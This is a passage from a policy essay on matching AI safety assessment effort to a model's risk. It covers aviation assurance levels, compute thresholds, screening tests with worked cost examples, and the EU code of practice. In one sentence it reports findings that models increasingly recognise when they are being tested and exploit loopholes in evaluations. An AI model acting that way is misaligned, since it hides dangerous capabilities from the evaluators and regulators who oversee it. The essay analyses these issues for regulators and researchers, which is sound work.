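The record suggests that an industry with long experience and conscientious checking can grade its assurance effort and still produce very safe software. It doesn't show how much safety the higher levels add, or how much safety an industry without that experience would lose by copying the lower ones.

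### What general-purpose models lack

Feakins argues that the use of safety cases in other industries is a reason to use them for AI only if the techniques behind them carry over too. One such technique, hazard assessment from a system's early design through its retirement, is largely missing from AI safety cases. In aviation, hazard assessment determines the assurance level, so without something similar an AI developer has no reliable way to choose one.

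Matching evidence to risk is difficult for a general-purpose model because the model has no fixed function. The effects of a wrong altitude reading in an aircraft are fairly well known, but a chatbot's answer might spoil a recipe or help someone attack a power grid. The FDA deals with this by assessing one context of use at a time. That works for a drug company using a model to select trial participants, but not for the AI laboratory that released the model for general use. The laboratory could grade its model by the worst imaginable use, but then nearly every general-purpose model would be in the top grade and proportionality would not reduce the assurance effort.

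A model's uses also change after release. A chemical site moves into the upper tier when its operator brings in more chlorine, a change the operator controls and can record. But users can give a model new tools, or retrain it if they have its weights, without telling the developer.

Aircraft designers can separate the entertainment system from the flight controls, so that a fault in Level E software doesn't affect Level A software. A language model uses largely the same parameters to write letters and to write malicious code, so its developer can't assign those tasks different levels in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report adds that AI systems may lack the structure and design that would give an assessor reasons to believe claims about them, so it may be impossible to construct a good safety case after the system has been built.

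The 2022 paper on machine learning in aircraft found that such software could meet the Level D objectives despite major incompatibilities with the standard. Level C would be harder because it calls for low-level requirements, which nobody writes for the individual parameters of a trained network. As with inability arguments, developers may be able to meet the lightest grade, but the next one up requires methods that don't yet exist.

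Finally, someone outside the firm can challenge the grade in these industries. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes how aviation vendors produce evidence and evaluators check it, and a chemical inspector can compare a site's tier with its stock records. AI models have no such record, so an outsider who wants to confirm a low grade needs access to the model and capability tests good enough to rule out serious harm. This may take much of the effort that the low grade was supposed to save.

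## Judging a model's risk before it has been fully assessed

Taken strictly, making the depth of an assessment depend on a model's risk is circular, because a developer who wants to do less assurance work on a low-risk model has to know that it is low-risk before doing the work that would establish this. Aircraft engineers can usually avoid this problem, but the main purpose of assessing a general-purpose model is to find out the worst it could do.

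Before fully assessing a model, developers can estimate its risk with an indicator that costs less to measure. The indicator only has to be right often enough to decide how thorough the assessment should be. If it overstates the risk, the developer wastes money assessing a harmless model, and the full assessment reveals the mistake. If it understates the risk, a dangerous model is released with too little evidence in its safety case, and perhaps nobody notices until it causes harm. The dangerous models an indicator misses therefore matter more than its average accuracy.

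Looking for easily checked signs of a model's risk is worthwhile only if risk varies widely between models, and it probably does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train their models, has a database of more than 3,700 models. By about mid-2025 it had identified only 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10^25 operations to train, the EU's cut-off for its strictest duties. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence about the most capable models. It records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That doubt does not arise for a model that does worse than public models on every dangerous task.

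### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

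*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for using compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training starts and knows it before release. Outsiders, including the companies that rent out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. And large training runs are expensive, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper with the same main title, had already argued that compute was the most suitable way to pick out models for further scrutiny, though neither paper treats it as a measurement of risk.

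The AI Act allows for signs of risk other than compute. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Commission considers when it classifies a model itself, concerns compute. But crossing the compute threshold triggers the presumption without anyone having to argue about the other criteria.

Even counting operations takes some judgement. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the EU's count covers pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that developers could use these exclusions to keep much of their work out of the count.

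Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a model used. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores for models whose true figure it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also found 22 models that it believed were under the EU's compute threshold, though it could not rule out that they exceeded it.

Where legislators set the compute threshold also matters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If the estimate is right, one of the most capable models at the time was above the EU's threshold but below California's.

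### More capability from less training compute

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method usually called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with smaller models distilled from it. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions. The parameter counts include only the parameters in use at any one time.

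| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept about 95% of R1's score in mathematics but only 69% of its score in science. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can preserve a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less, and that it saves much more compute for narrow abilities. The small model's compute could therefore badly mislead a regulator worried about one narrow ability, such as finding flaws in software.

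If lawmakers add the stronger model's compute to the small model's total, a start-up that trained a letter-drafting model on a few thousand examples from a leading chatbot might also exceed the cut-off. If they don't, a developer can move a dangerous ability into a model that the cut-off doesn't cover.

Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and the same model usually does better on hard problems when it has more time. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU's cut-off and the US government's former one both leave out the computation a model uses to answer. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that can make many attempts or reason for longer. A developer could therefore correctly assess a model under a tight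 time limit, while a customer who runs the same model with more computation gets a more dangerous system.

The training behind these reasoning models has also weakened the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding and search, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI expected this drop in compute to be temporary, but a regulator ranking the two models by compute in 2025 would probably have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 for those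 tasks.

Finally, better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours strict controls on AI, suggests that the compute needed to match a level somebody has already reached might fall sixtyfold a year. At tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today takes 10^25 next year and 10^24 the year after. At twofold, the drop to 10^25 takes more than three years, and at sixtyfold about seven months. Both estimates rely on few data points, because many developers don't publish their training compute, so a legislature couldn't safely write a schedule of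 adjustments into law.

It isn't obvious whether regulators should raise or lower the compute cut-off over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they must lower it if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the cut-off. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as efficiency improves. A cut-off that picks out only the top 20 has to rise as the leading developers scale up.

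Both positions are reasonable, but a threshold has to fall to track a fixed level of danger and rise to track novelty, so a single number can't do both for long. The proportionality claim is about danger. A model that was dangerously capable two years ago doesn't become safe because 20 others have overtaken it, although by then people may know more about it and have better defences. But lowering the threshold would bring in a growing number of harmless models, and their developers would need some other way to show that the models deserve a light assessment.

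### Regulating firms and not models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025) proposes dropping model-based cut-offs as the main trigger for regulation. The paper, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, includes a sample law that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a product's risk depends on the firm's continuing conduct. A drug, by contrast, usually doesn't get riskier after it leaves the factory.

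They argue in part that compute cut-offs already miss important models. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months later, and was probably trained with well under 10^26 operations. They also list questions that a compute rule would have to settle, such as whether to count failed training runs, or what to do when a covered model helps design a more efficient one. A law that named dangerous abilities directly would give developers a reason not to look for them.

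Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't belong to any one model. A spy might steal an algorithm, an employee might sabotage a firm's safety systems, or a developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the cut-off. Developers also alter models so often that it is hard to say when one has become a new model. A covered firm could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found, and report separately before any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

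Erben and colleagues don't discuss this proposal, but their study suggests a reply. They accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened, but still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment because other measures do worse on the qualities a regulator needs. Compute also tracks cost, so it has some of the advantages of a spending test, and unlike a firm's total budget, it gives a regulator some information about the particular model. A company could spend $1 billion and release only a model that drafts letters, while a much smaller company could distill a dangerous capability from another developer's model.

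Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a version of this objection themselves. They think that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, firm-based regulation would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they admit they have no very good answer for what it would leave uncovered.

A more basic limit is that the proposal ties duties to the size of a firm's research effort rather than to the risk of each model. A covered firm that releases both a frontier model and a letter-drafting model still has to decide how much assurance each one needs. Regulators can use the spending test to decide which firms to watch, and it probably works better than compute for that purpose, but they can't use it to decide how detailed a safety case should be.

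### Capability, release, users and comparison

An alternative is to test what a model can do. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from a diverse set of benchmarks into a simple measure of general capability. This would catch a small reasoning model that the compute threshold misses. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores.

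A test aimed at the dangerous area avoids that problem, but it is already part of the assessment whose depth it is meant to determine. Its result may also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The mode of release is easier to check, since a developer has either published a model's weights or kept them private. It affects how much harm a given ability could do, because a developer can't withdraw published weights or monitor what people do with them. But it gives almost no information about the ability itself. It also doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, for instance to do research or trade on financial markets, because these aren't released publicly.

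The number of users helps in judging the risk of a different kind of harm. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) explain that reach might matter for a model of modest ability because a slight political bias, which hardly affects one conversation, could shift public opinion across millions of users. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe.

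The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, since one capable attacker may be enough. Developers also learn that number only after release, too late to decide how much testing to do beforehand. Röttger and colleagues' distinction also complicates the idea that models fall on a scale from low to high risk. A popular but mediocre chatbot and a little-used but highly capable hacking tool need different assessments, and neither assessment is a lighter version of the other.

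A developer can also compare a new model with ones already available. If an accepted reference model has similar abilities and has caused no serious harm, the new one probably needs less assurance work. But the comparison goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A model well ahead of every open-weight model in January might have had an open-weight equal by May. If the law allowed less assurance whenever similar models were public, the work required for that model would have fallen sharply even though the model was no safer.

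Models with similar overall scores can also differ in their most dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind the US in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. This is good evidence that the gap in general capabilities was small, but it doesn't establish that the gap in cyber capabilities was. Small increases in risk can also add up when each new model is compared only with an earlier one. If each model is 5% riskier than the one before it, no single increase looks important, but the risk doubles after about 15 releases.

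Because these signs miss different things, a regulator could use all of them and require a deeper assessment if any one gives cause for concern. That would miss fewer dangerous models but flag more harmless ones. Suppose there are five signs, each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that none of them flags a given harmless model is 0.9^5, or 59%, so 41% of harmless models would get the deeper assessment and proportionality would save much less effort.

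### The EU's legal test for an evaluation

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, February 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to say how much testing is proportionate. It draws on workshops organised by the Commission's AI Office, where several of its authors work, though they write in a personal capacity. EU law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and the article applies this test to requiring a developer to run a particular evaluation.

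A suitable evaluation provides enough information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues offer four criteria:

- **Realistic:** it reflects real conditions, such as noisy inputs and incomplete information.
- **Sensitive:** it detects meaningful changes in performance, so it can't be so easy that every model passes or so hard that every model fails.
- **Specific:** it tests abilities that matter to a defined route to harm.
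- **Rigorous:** it follows the science of measurement, so that its results are valid and reliable.

These are matters of degree, and Mougan and colleagues propose deciding case by case, with advice from scientists, how far an evaluation must meet each one.

An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes the computing, time and staff needed to develop and run it, as well as intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or interruptions to the service. A regulator can plot each way of running an evaluation as a point on a chart, with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other, and remove every point for which another is at least as effective and less burdensome. The remaining points form a frontier, along which the regulator can get more information only by imposing more burden.

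Balancing means choosing a point on this frontier. The regulator weighs the information from an evaluation against its burden, taking account of the model's risk and the provider's capacity. A small developer might therefore get a lighter evaluation than a large one for an equally risky model. Suitability and necessity rule out useless and wasteful evaluations, but a quick test and a month-long one can both be on the frontier. The circularity returns here, because choosing between them depends on the risk that the evaluation is meant to help determine.

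Mougan and colleagues respond by estimating the risk in stages. The first estimate can come from early indicators, such as the training data, the development methods and the planned scale of release. The developer then runs a test that takes little effort, such as a multiple-choice test, and can stop if the model clearly fails. If the result is inconclusive or worrying, the developer moves on to longer and more realistic tasks until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach. Mougan and colleagues add that the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, weighs considerably in favour of continuing until the evaluators reach that confidence.

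Their worked case is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it adds | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to code with deliberately planted flaws | Low setup and running costs |
| BountyBench | Resembles experts' working conditions and covers more kinds of task | Several systems to set up, and more computing |
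| CyberGym | Tests the whole process realistically on a larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the most expensive |

HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym can each reach some level of effectiveness that neither of the others can reach with less burden, so all three are on the frontier and can count as necessary. HonestCyberEval is useful as a low-burden screening test that shows whether a model needs a fuller evaluation. Because it gives the model so much help, failing it is informative, but passing it is only a weak sign of danger. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default, and ask for BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

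This is sensible, but it assumes that a model which fails an easy version of a task will also fail the hard version. That is usually true of people, but Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems failing at some simple tasks while excelling at difficult ones. A model might fail HonestCyberEval because it handles the test's format badly, then find real flaws when a skilled attacker gives it better tools. Mougan and colleagues ask for a convincing and unambiguous failure, which helps, but evaluators still have to decide what counts as one.

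The article acknowledges that nobody has established how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable, or how to decide that two evaluations are equally effective when one is better on some dimensions and worse on others. Researchers also need ways to make evaluations cheaper and less intrusive without losing information. Even if these problems were solved, weighing information against burden would require a value judgement. The article ranks the three cyber evaluations by description and gives no prices or error rates for them. A regulator would need both to decide when a developer may stop testing.

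### What a screening test saves and misses

Invented figures can at least show how those prices and error rates would matter. Suppose developers are about to release 100 models, five of which are dangerous. A full test costs $1 million per model and is always right. A light test costs $20,000 per model and flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Only flagged models go on to the full test.

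The light test costs $2 million for all 100 models. On average it flags 4.5 of the five dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones, and fully testing those 14 costs $14 million. Staging therefore costs $16 million instead of the $100 million for fully testing every model, but it misses half a dangerous model on average.

Compared with testing every model fully, this version of staging saves $84 million but adds an expected 0.5 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than $168 million. The cost of a miss is the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model that nobody has recognised as dangerous. If such a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, a miss costs $100 million and staging is worthwhile. If the chance is 2%, a miss costs $200 million and testing every model fully would be better.

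Evaluators could make the light test more cautious by flagging weaker signs of danger, so that it caught 99% of the dangerous models but also flagged 40% of the safe ones. They could also under-elicit, which means testing a model too weakly to bring out what it can do, for example by giving it poor instructions or too little time. Suppose that the light test then catches only 60% of the dangerous models, while still flagging 10% of the safe ones.

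| Approach | Average number of full tests | Cost of testing | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every model | 100 | $100 million | 0 |
| Cautious light test (catches 99%) | 43 | $45 million | 0.05 |
| Original light test (catches 90%) | 14 | $16 million | 0.5 |
| Weak light test (catches 60%) | 12.5 | $14.5 million | 2 |

If a miss costs $200 million, the cautious version is the best option. Its testing and expected harm total about $55 million, compared with $100 million for fully testing every model and $116 million for the original light test. High stakes are therefore a reason to flag more models, but not necessarily to abandon screening.

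The saving also depends on how many models are dangerous. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the original version of staging would save money as long as a miss cost less than $872 million. If 50 in 100 were dangerous, a miss would have to cost less than $9.6 million. Screening therefore makes much more sense for ordinary releases than for the leading laboratories' newest models, a larger share of which may well be dangerous.

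The weak test costs developers the least. It saves them $1.5 million compared with the original light test because 1.5 more dangerous models escape the full test, a saving of $1 million for each extra dangerous model released. If each miss costs $100 million, the total cost of testing and expected harm rises from $66 million to $214.5 million, but the developers' accounts include only the saving. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a team that ran the light test badly would have fewer expensive assessments to do.

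A regulator would have trouble noticing the difference, because the original light test passes 86 models and the weak one passes 87.5. The regulator could pick ten models that passed and test them fully for $10 million, but this would find a dangerous model only about 6% of the time with the original test and about 21% with the weak one.

Running the light test on models that full assessments have already shown to be dangerous would be more informative. Out of 20 such models, the original test should flag about 18 and the weak one about 12. But this requires doing the full assessments first, and the result holds for a new model only if its dangerous abilities show up in tests as readily as theirs did.

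## Graded duties in the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale harms that those models' capabilities make possible. The Act doesn't specify how thorough an assessment should be. Independent experts worked out much of the detail in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter is meant to match developers' duties to the risk of each model.

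The code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), complying with the code creates a presumption that the developer complies with the Act, although the code states that adherence isn't conclusive evidence.

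### What is fixed and what can vary

The chapter begins with recitals, which guide how developers and regulators interpret the duties. Under the proportionality principle in recital (c), the degree of scrutiny, particularly the level of detail in documents and reports, should match the systemic risk, and developers need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Taken alone, this principle might let the developer of a mildly risky model run an old benchmark and write a two-page report.

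Under Recital (a), developers will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. A developer who wants to use simpler methods therefore has to justify them.

To rule out a risk conclusively with a simpler method, a developer has to know how large the method's error could be, and developers usually learn this by comparing the method with a better one. So the exception will probably be most useful for kinds of model that researchers have already studied closely.

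Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. It specifies only that developers should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Poor data don't automatically put a model in the highest grade, and the recital doesn't state how much more testing such data require.

The duties that follow the recitals mostly specify the quality of the work but not the quantity. Evaluations, risk models and risk estimates must all be at least state of the art, while the number and detail of the risk scenarios and the breadth of the background research need only be appropriate. Developers must also test their safeguards in proportion to how much they rely on them, so the same goal requires less evidence where the risk is lower. A developer with a sound argument that its model is unable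 to cause serious harm has little reason to attack its own misuse filters, but one whose model could help build a weapon must attack them seriously.

### Light tests, safety margins and the written justification

Under Measure 1.2, developers run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify. A trigger might be a certain amount of training compute, a new stage of development or wider access for users. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations. If the tests, a serious incident or monitoring after release raises concerns, the developer must broaden or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one. Mougan and colleagues cite this measure as matching their proposal for staged testing.

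But developers must still complete the full assessment before putting any covered model on the market, even if it does well on a light test. In the invented example of 100 models, nearly all the saved effort came from models that passed the light test and skipped the full one. Measure 1.2 doesn't allow that, so it neither saves that effort nor causes the extra missed models. It mainly saves developers from repeating the full assessment every time they change something.

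A full assessment covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explains how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. The developer must also include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, errors such as under-elicitation, and people getting around the safeguards.

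METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, gives a sample tier in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Suppose tests put a new model at five hours. If better tools could later raise that figure by 30%, and the tests might have understated it by another 30%, the developer should plan for 5 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 8.5 hours, which puts the model in the tier. With allowances of 20% each, the figure is 7.2 hours and the model stays below the tier. The code doesn't set either allowance, so a small change in the developer's assumptions can decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

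The developer reports its conclusions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, including any influence from outside evaluators.

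This is much like a safety case. The tiers help define the objective, the test results are the evidence, and the conditions limit the scope. The main difference is that the developer doesn't have to set out a hierarchy of claims and link each one to its evidence, so a weak step may be hard to find. The developer also doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if the developer provides the justification in an interim report.

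Appendix 3.4 contains one of the code's few figures for the depth of evaluation. Evaluators need enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and the code gives 20 business days or more as an example for most cases. A developer could therefore argue for less, but the figure hardly varies with risk. Time is also a weak measure of assurance effort, since two people with one benchmark and 50 people with a laboratory can both take four weeks.

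### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 contains the chapter's clearest relief for low-risk releases. It lets a developer compare a new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. A model can serve as a reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
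- The developer making the comparison has sufficient visibility into its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three more:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different route to harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, state-of-the-art light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
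- No known difference in design, tools or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially.

The developer must add a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference. If the comparison holds for a risk, the developer doesn't have to have independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or give them access to assess it afterwards. It can also skip the public summary of its report. If the comparison holds for every risk the developer has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates otherwise due for its most capable models.

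The developer still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report. Unlike the light tests in Measure 1.2, these benchmarks work as a screening test, because a good result lets the developer skip some work. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, explained the purpose of this provision in an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. In his example, Anthropic trains new large, medium and small versions of Claude, called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and releases them together. If it could show that Opus was safe and gave the other two similar safeguards, it would spend most of its effort on Opus and have very little to do specifically for Sonnet and Haiku.

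That is a sensible use of proportionality, but the text exempts developers from less than Campos suggests. It removes outside evaluation but doesn't expressly remove the developer's own. Appendix 2 refers to "reduced parts" of the full assessment, so its drafters apparently expected some reduction in-house too, but they didn't list the parts. How much work Anthropic saved on Haiku would depend on what the AI Office considered appropriate.

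#### Older models as references

A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the code. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that the AI Office can enforce the rules for existing models only from 2027, so a developer might rely on such a model well before anyone checks it.

Claude Opus 4 shows why this could matter. Anthropic released it in May 2025 and, as METR notes, took the precaution of treating it as if it might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk, so it added safeguards. If Anthropic now released a small, cheap model with similar abilities and safeguards, it could try to use Opus 4 as the reference for biological risk. Outside evaluators might then never test either model to the code's standard.

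A supporter of the provision could point to older models' public record, which is good evidence about everyday failures because people have had a huge number of conversations with these models, but poor evidence about rare disasters. A model released in June 2025 had been public for about 18 months by December 2026. Even if nobody had used it to cause a catastrophe in that time, the rule for clean trials would only put the rate below 3/1.5, or about two catastrophes a year, with 95% confidence.

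This weakness does limited damage because the new model must be no more capable than its reference, apart from minor gains. A laboratory couldn't justify a 2026 frontier model by comparing it with one from early 2025. The problem arises with small models that are as capable as the best of the previous generation, and developers may well regard many of those as low-risk.

Minor gains could also add up over a series of comparisons if a model that skipped outside evaluation can itself become a reference. The chapter is probably best read as ruling this out, since such a model hasn't completed every part of the full assessment, but the text is unclear. The AI Office could usefully clarify it.

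#### Visibility into the reference

The code assumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models, and into any other model for which it has everything needed for the full assessment, including the parameters. In every other case, the developer must argue that it knows enough to meet the visibility condition.

This is reasonable because two models can get the same benchmark scores while one has much weaker safeguards, and a firm that can only use a rival's chatbot through a website may not be able to tell. But rivals seldom share the necessary information, and full reports go to the AI Office, not to competitors. Models with public weights are easier to study, although the weights don't show how the developer trained them or what safeguards it uses in its own service.

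A laboratory releasing its tenth model may therefore have nine possible references, while a firm releasing its first has none of its own. The two new models could be equally risky, yet only the laboratory could easily avoid outside evaluation. The AI Office holds the reports it would need to make some of these comparisons for a newcomer, but the chapter doesn't assign it that task.

### Relief for weaker models and smaller firms

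Developers normally have to protect a covered model's weights from theft, including by insiders and by outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. They are exempt from these security duties if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public, apparently because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

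This exemption applies even if the public model is unsafe. It covers only the risk that theft would add, so the developer still has to assess whether the new model is acceptable. Open-weight models have been following the best closed ones so closely that a closed model might qualify within months of its release. The code doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths, though a model that is worse than the public one overall but better at hacking could still be worth stealing.

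Relief based on firm size is separate, although recital (h) also calls it "proportionate". Small and medium-sized firms, and those in the next size band up, can give less detail in their reports as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, where a larger firm would use a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

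None of this permits a small firm to accept more risk or run weaker evaluations. The savings are mainly in paperwork and management, so they may not reduce a small firm's overall costs much. They can also make reporting less proportionate to risk. A small firm with a dangerous model could send the AI Office a less detailed report than a large firm with a safer one, although the AI Office would need more detail about the dangerous model.

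### Three releases under the code

Suppose a large laboratory has trained a model that outperforms every earlier one and plans to sell access to it. The laboratory has no suitable reference model, so it must meet nearly every duty in the chapter. It must run light tests during training, assess at least the four listed risks with state-of-the-art methods, and find outside evaluators. It must also secure the weights and send the AI Office a full report. After release, it must monitor the model, give outside evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and generally update the report every six months. If the model contributes to a serious cyber-attack, the laboratory must send a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

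Three months later the laboratory fine-tunes the same model to write better French. If light tests find no material change in the model's capabilities or behavior, the original justification still holds and the laboratory doesn't need a new full assessment. If the tests leave some doubt, the laboratory can use the original model as a reference, since it has full visibility into that model and the AI Office already has the model's report. It would then compare the two models and avoid another outside evaluation.

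The outcome would be different if the update also let the model run programs on users' computers. Giving a model new tools can undermine the original justification, in which case the laboratory must complete a full assessment before releasing the change. It could reuse any earlier results that were still valid, perhaps including most of those on biological weapons.

Finally, suppose a start-up has used more than 10^25 operations to train a general assistant, but used them inefficiently, so its model is weaker in every respect than one anyone can download. The start-up is exempt from the security duties and can write a less detailed report, but it must still fully assess the four risks. It must also get an outside evaluation unless the public model qualifies as a reference. That is unlikely if the public model's developer released it in 2026 and never sent the AI Office a report. An older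 public model might qualify, if the start-up could find out enough about it.

| Duty | New frontier model | Minor update | Start-up's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment before release | Yes | Only if the old justification is in doubt | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Yes, if qualified evaluators are available | No, if the comparison holds | Yes, unless it has a valid reference |
| Security for the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
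| Report to the AI Office | Full | Update only if the old justification is in doubt | Less detail allowed |

The frontier model and the minor update fit the proportionality claim well. The start-up's model fits badly, because its developer may have to pay for an outside evaluation of something less capable than a free alternative. Under the AI Act, a developer can also try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute cut-off. Success would remove these duties, but the start-up would first need good evidence about its model. Campos mentions that the code's chairs had publicly suggested raising the cut-off to 10^26 operations, which might exempt many such firms without their having to make this case.

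### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Since 10 August, an implementing regulation has governed access to models, the choice of independent experts and the procedure for fines (published in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

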